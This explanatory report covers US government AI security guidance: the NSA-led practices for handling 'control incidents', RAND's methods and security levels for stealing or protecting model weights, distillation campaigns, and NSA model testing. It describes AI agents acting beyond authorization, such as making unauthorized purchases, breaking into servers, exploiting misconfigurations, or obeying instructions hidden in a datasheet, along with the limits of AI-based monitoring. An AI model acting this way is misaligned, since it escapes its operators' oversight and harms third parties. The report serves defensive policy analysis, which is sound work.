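In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident, the AI system is the source. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. A control incident can also happen without a break-in, for instance if an agent operates machinery or makes a payment without authorization.

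The distinction may be hard to apply. An agent may read thousands of web pages during a task, and investigators could need days to find out whether one of them contained a hidden instruction. The NSA's press release blurs the definition by describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". That wording would include the agent tricked by the datasheet. It might also exclude an incident confined to a developer's own test servers, which the guidance counts even if it affects no one outside. The guidance's definition is more useful for prevention because an internal incident can reveal a weakness before it harms anyone outside.

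### The ten practices

The ten practices fall into five stages:

- **Prepare:** build technical controls (1), and get the organization and its staff ready to respond (2).
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity (3), and validate and secure the monitors themselves (4).
- **Respond:** collect, keep and analyze evidence (5), and contain and shut down the unwanted activity (6).
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work (7).
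- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties (8), notify the government (9), and share information publicly (10).

Suppose a company tests a purchasing agent in a simulated shop, and the agent places an order with a real supplier. Under the first practice, the company should already have told the agent what the task covers, given it only the access it needs, and restricted its network connections to an approved list. It should also have a policy for which events trigger which response, and software to enforce it. Under the second, it should have agreed on how to grade the severity of an incident, rehearsed its response, and set up a way for outsiders, such as the supplier, to report problems.

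Once a monitor or the supplier reports a problem, the company stops the agent and preserves the logs. Before restarting the test, it checks that the agent can no longer reach real shops. Johnson reports that the agencies want senior executives to hear about the risks before they help decide whether to pause or restart a project. The company then settles the order with the supplier, tells the government, and publishes information that other developers could learn from.

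Several of the technical controls also appear in the 2024 guidance, but for a different reason. In 2024, the approved list of connections was meant to stop code that an outsider had hidden in a model file. The later guidance tells operators to assume that agents themselves will "frequently locate and exploit" misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. An open port that outsiders might have overlooked for months therefore needs fixing before the test begins.

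The advice on monitoring may be the hardest to follow. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to watch and restrain the models under test. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organization METR, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because their tests produce so much data. Reviewers could check a sample of the records and everything the software flags, but they would still miss any problems outside the sample that the software didn't flag.

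The agencies also want developers to work with independent auditors. Critics quoted by CyberScoop complain that OpenAI and Anthropic already depend too much on a few little-known research organizations, including METR, and ask why the companies don't hire established cybersecurity firms. Both kinds of expertise seem necessary, since a security firm knows how to investigate a break-in but may have little experience working out why a model behaves as it does.

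Reporting is voluntary, like the rest of the guidance, and companies have no common severity scale yet. The agencies ask each organization to set its own severity scores, so two developers could grade the same event differently. They list the subject as an area for future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on a workshop that more than 400 people attended in May. The plans for future work include updating NIST's general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility when something goes wrong.

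## What part does the Center play in protecting model weights?

The Center's main public advice on model weights is three bullet points in the 2024 guidance and a few related measures elsewhere in the document. Congress and the president have since given it the larger tasks of writing guidance on preventing theft by foreign states and helping AI companies protect their models. It had not visibly completed either by early December 2026. The NSA's director also has a separate role in testing unreleased models, which is easy to mistake for the Center's work.

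### How someone could steal a model

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and listed 38 methods that could help an attacker obtain a model's weights. Most of the methods are familiar from other kinds of espionage.

Even if a developer keeps its model weights on a guarded server, attackers could have several ways to steal them. A hacker with a stolen password might find a copy that a research team left on a less protected machine and forgot about. An engineer with legitimate access might copy the weights for a bribe or under threat, and a foreign intelligence service might get one of its own people hired. An attacker could also go through a supplier, such as the maintainer of a software library that the developer uses. RAND's list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover.

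The experts disagreed about some of the more exotic methods, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. They judged eight of the 38 methods probably infeasible for criminal groups and insiders but feasible for leading state hackers. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and perhaps two. Those cases involved Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither is known to have been espionage. The lack of known espionage is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts told RAND that most attacks by the best-resourced states never become public.

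The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. Copying two terabytes out over a 10-gigabit connection would take about 27 minutes, but it would take about 23 days if the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second. Few people need a full copy of the weights to do their jobs, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's basic design.

### Why distillation needs other defenses

Attackers can distill a model through the same interface paying customers use, without access to the weights, so encryption and guarded servers don't stop them. The developer has to identify which customers are collecting training data and limit how much they can collect.

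This is hard against an organized opponent. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about this. They say the companies spread their requests across developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide users' details, and switch routes automatically when a developer blocks one.

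One of RAND's measures is to limit queries from each login. A limit of 10,000 questions a day would slow a single account, but a company with 500 accounts could still ask five million a day. The agencies describe a model's step-by-step reasoning as a target. Developers can hide it, but honest customers then have less to check.

The advisory lists the NSA, CISA and the FBI as authors but, unlike the 2024 guidance, does not list the Center. It is therefore evidence of the NSA's work on distillation, but the Center's role in that work is unknown.

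### The 2024 advice and RAND's security levels

The 2024 guidance tells operators to harden the interfaces that give access to the weights. For example, an API should return only the data that a task requires. An interface that returns the probability of every possible next word gives an attacker much more information than one that returns only a sentence. The agencies present this restriction as a defense against "model inversion", which usually means reconstructing training data from a model's answers. It also hinders model extraction, the more relevant threat here, in which an attacker calculates weights from the outputs.

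The agencies also recommend hardware protections where feasible, such as disabling communication features that the storage hardware doesn't need and guarding against spies who infer secrets from a machine's radio emissions, power use or timing.

Finally, operators should "aggressively isolate" the stored weights in a protected vault, a separate restricted zone of the network, or a hardware security module. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device normally used for encryption keys, which are tiny, so it is an unlikely place to store terabytes of weights. Isolated storage also doesn't protect the copy in use, because a server has to load and decrypt the weights to run the model.

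Elsewhere, the NSA and its partners recommend limiting access to a few privileged users under two-person control, so that nobody can reach the weights alone. Of the document's recommendations, this is probably the best protection against a bribed engineer.

RAND sorts its own measures into five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system could probably withstand. The 2024 guidance does not use these levels, but much of its advice resembles measures from the first four:

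| Level | Attackers | Some of RAND's measures | Similar advice in the 2024 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Basic encryption of weights, multifactor login | Encrypted weights, phishing-resistant login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, keys in a management system, monitoring of copies | Keys in a hardware security module |
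| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, insider threat program | Hardened interfaces, two-person control |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, protection from simple emanation attacks, hardware limits on output | Isolated storage, protection from emanations |

The three bullet points on weights therefore correspond to levels meant to stop serious criminals and state hackers. But RAND's levels are cumulative, so an organization that stores its weights in an isolated vault but neglects its suppliers has not reached SL4. The 2024 guidance also has no equivalent of RAND's hardware limit on output or its insider threat program.

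RAND recommends that organizations keep weights on a small number of monitored systems. The 2024 guidance, however, advises operators to archive releases, and each archived release is another copy to guard.

Many readers of the 2024 guidance have little reason to fear weight theft. The contractor that makes hydraulic parts downloaded a free model, and RAND points out that securing a particular copy of a public model has no value. The contractor would have a reason to protect the weights if it trained the model further on its drawings, because the new weights may contain parts of those drawings.

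The developers of the most advanced models have far more to lose and may need RAND's top security level, SL5, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for AI data centers, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. The NSA is one of the few organizations likely to know what such attackers can do.

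### From a playbook to Section 6601

In June 2025 two Republicans and two Democrats in the House introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). It would have ordered the NSA's director, acting through the Center, to write an "AI Security Playbook" for AI whose theft would pose a grave threat to national security. The playbook would have had to identify weaknesses at data centers and developers, and strategies against theft by states and other well-resourced attackers.

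The most ambitious part of the bill would have required the director to identify any levels of security achievable only with substantial government involvement, and to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment. The description would have had to cover security clearances, counterintelligence and the protection of weights. The bill expressly did not authorize regulation on this basis.

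A Senate bill from November, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), dropped the hypothetical project but still required procedures to protect model weights and ways to vet staff. Both bills required the director to interview experts, visit AI facilities and work with a research center that had studied how to protect models from nation-states. The House bill required reports to Congress 90 and 270 days after enactment, and the Senate bill required them after 180 and 365 days.

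Congress enacted a narrower text in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) amends the law that established the Center and adds a duty to develop guidance against technology theft "by nation-state adversaries". The director must identify vulnerabilities, the parts of AI development that would help an adversary most, and strategies for defense and recovery. The section doesn't mention weights or personnel vetting, though weights clearly fall within its scope.

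Section 6601 also makes cooperation with companies and researchers optional, sets no deadline, and requires no progress report. It leaves "technology theft" undefined, whereas both bills defined it to include exploiting public interfaces, which would cover distillation. But unlike the bills, it isn't limited to AI whose theft would be a grave threat.

The director must publish the guidance but may do so at a classified level. No public version appears to have come out by early December 2026, almost a year after enactment. A classified version could exist, but a developer whose security staff lack clearances couldn't read it.

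### Partnerships with willing companies

The Center got a more practical task in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. Most of the memorandum is about adopting AI faster, which GovExec (2026) linked to a growing White House view that security agencies were moving too slowly. But section 4(c) orders partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against malicious distillation. It gave this job, with a deadline of 120 days (3 October), to the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence, and the NSA's director, who is to act through the Center.

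The memorandum permits several kinds of help:

- threat intelligence, such as a warning that a foreign service is targeting a company's engineers;
- joint red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- assistance with vetting personnel;
- joint security research that companies can't undertake alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centers;
- technical support like that which military suppliers receive.

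Vetting may be the most valuable of these, because a company can call an applicant's former employers but can't search intelligence files for the applicant's name. It is also the most delicate, because a company would find it hard to hire someone the government had warned it about, and the memorandum does not specify whether an applicant would learn of an adverse finding or could challenge it.

Section 4(c) gives the Center the specific task of working with AI developers, which the 2024 law did not. The section itself provides no money, and companies do not have to take part.

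By 6 December, two months after the deadline, neither the agencies nor any company appeared to have announced a partnership under this clause, though some may be secret. Tucker (2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*) reported in August that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticized its strategy as "ad-hoc". This is evidence of cooperation with the White House, but it doesn't show that the Center was involved. The guidance the Center helped release in October is about incidents in training and testing.

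### The NSA director's role in testing models

The White House gave the NSA a different job in Executive Order 14409, signed three days before the memorandum. The order names the agency's director several times but never the Center. The director may well use the Center's staff, but no public document establishes that.

The order gave several departments 60 days to develop classified benchmarks to measure how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models score high enough to count as covered frontier models. The departments also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

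The tests measure what a model could do to other people's computers, not how well its developer guards it. But a high score is a reason to protect the weights better, because a model that is very good at breaking into networks is worth more to a thief. Testing may also create a new place to steal the weights from. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a company's own service or running a version inside a government environment. Running it there would probably put a copy of the weights on government servers.

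In August 2026, according to Defense One, the White House told major developers that the program would not include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Testing before release would be most useful for these models, because a company can restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The exclusion therefore makes less sense for a program about dangerous cyber abilities than it would for one meant only to prevent theft, which isn't a concern when the developer plans to publish the weights.

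The program may be less voluntary in practice than it is officially. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on 6 December, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

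VandeHei also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the government's civilian AI testing center about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it, but it was unclear whether all of them paused. The article cites no source for these claims and names no model that the government stopped, so the account of rejected models needs confirmation. If the fear of theft was real, officials were worried about research results as well as weights, and results are much smaller and easier to steal.

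### Can the NSA guard models that it wants to use?

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026, "We want access to all the models". The agency was already experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to New York Times reporting that Defense One cites. Its staff were testing the defenses of US military networks and how well the model could spot weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

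An agency with such plans is in an awkward position as a security adviser. A developer that shows the NSA how it stores its weights is showing them to a customer that wants the model and a spy agency whose work includes breaking into computers. NSPM-11 makes the problem worse. Besides ordering help for companies, it directs security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay and to ensure that no company can disable a model their missions depend on. The surest way to ensure this is to hold a copy of the weights, but that creates another copy that someone could steal. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

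The NSA and the developers, though, mostly want the same thing when it comes to foreign theft. The agency gains nothing if China obtains an American model, so it has good reason to give honest advice on keeping intruders out. Their interests conflict more seriously over model flaws that the agency could exploit itself, and over how much access the government should have.

The executive order offers some protection by making the government's access to covered frontier models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Limits on use could stop the NSA from turning a model it received for testing into a tool for operations. But the order doesn't define "appropriate", and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The requirements also apply only to access under the voluntary arrangement,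 so if the NSA bought a model, the contract would set the terms.

Developers also have no clear way to contest the "covered frontier model" label. The tests are classified, and the NSA's director makes the decision. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" but provides no way to appeal. A company that thought its score was wrong might not be able to find out which tasks its model had performed.

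The best reply to this objection is that the label has few formal consequences. The order states that its section on model testing does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so a developer may legally release a covered model without the government's permission. This answers the objection as a matter of law, but it is a weaker answer to informal pressure, especially on companies that want federal contracts. If VandeHei's account is right, some developers have already held back models without a licensing rule, and they would have had even less opportunity to challenge the decision than under a public licensing rule.

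Defenders of the NSA's role can argue that nobody else could do the job. VandeHei asserts that it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. This argument is strong where the work depends on secret intelligence, but weaker for general advice on storing weights, because RAND published a far more detailed account than the 2024 guidance. The NSA's expertise also isn't a reason for the people who advise companies to work alongside those who want to use the models. The NSA could separate the two groups and restrict what passes between them, but neither the order nor the memorandum requires it to.
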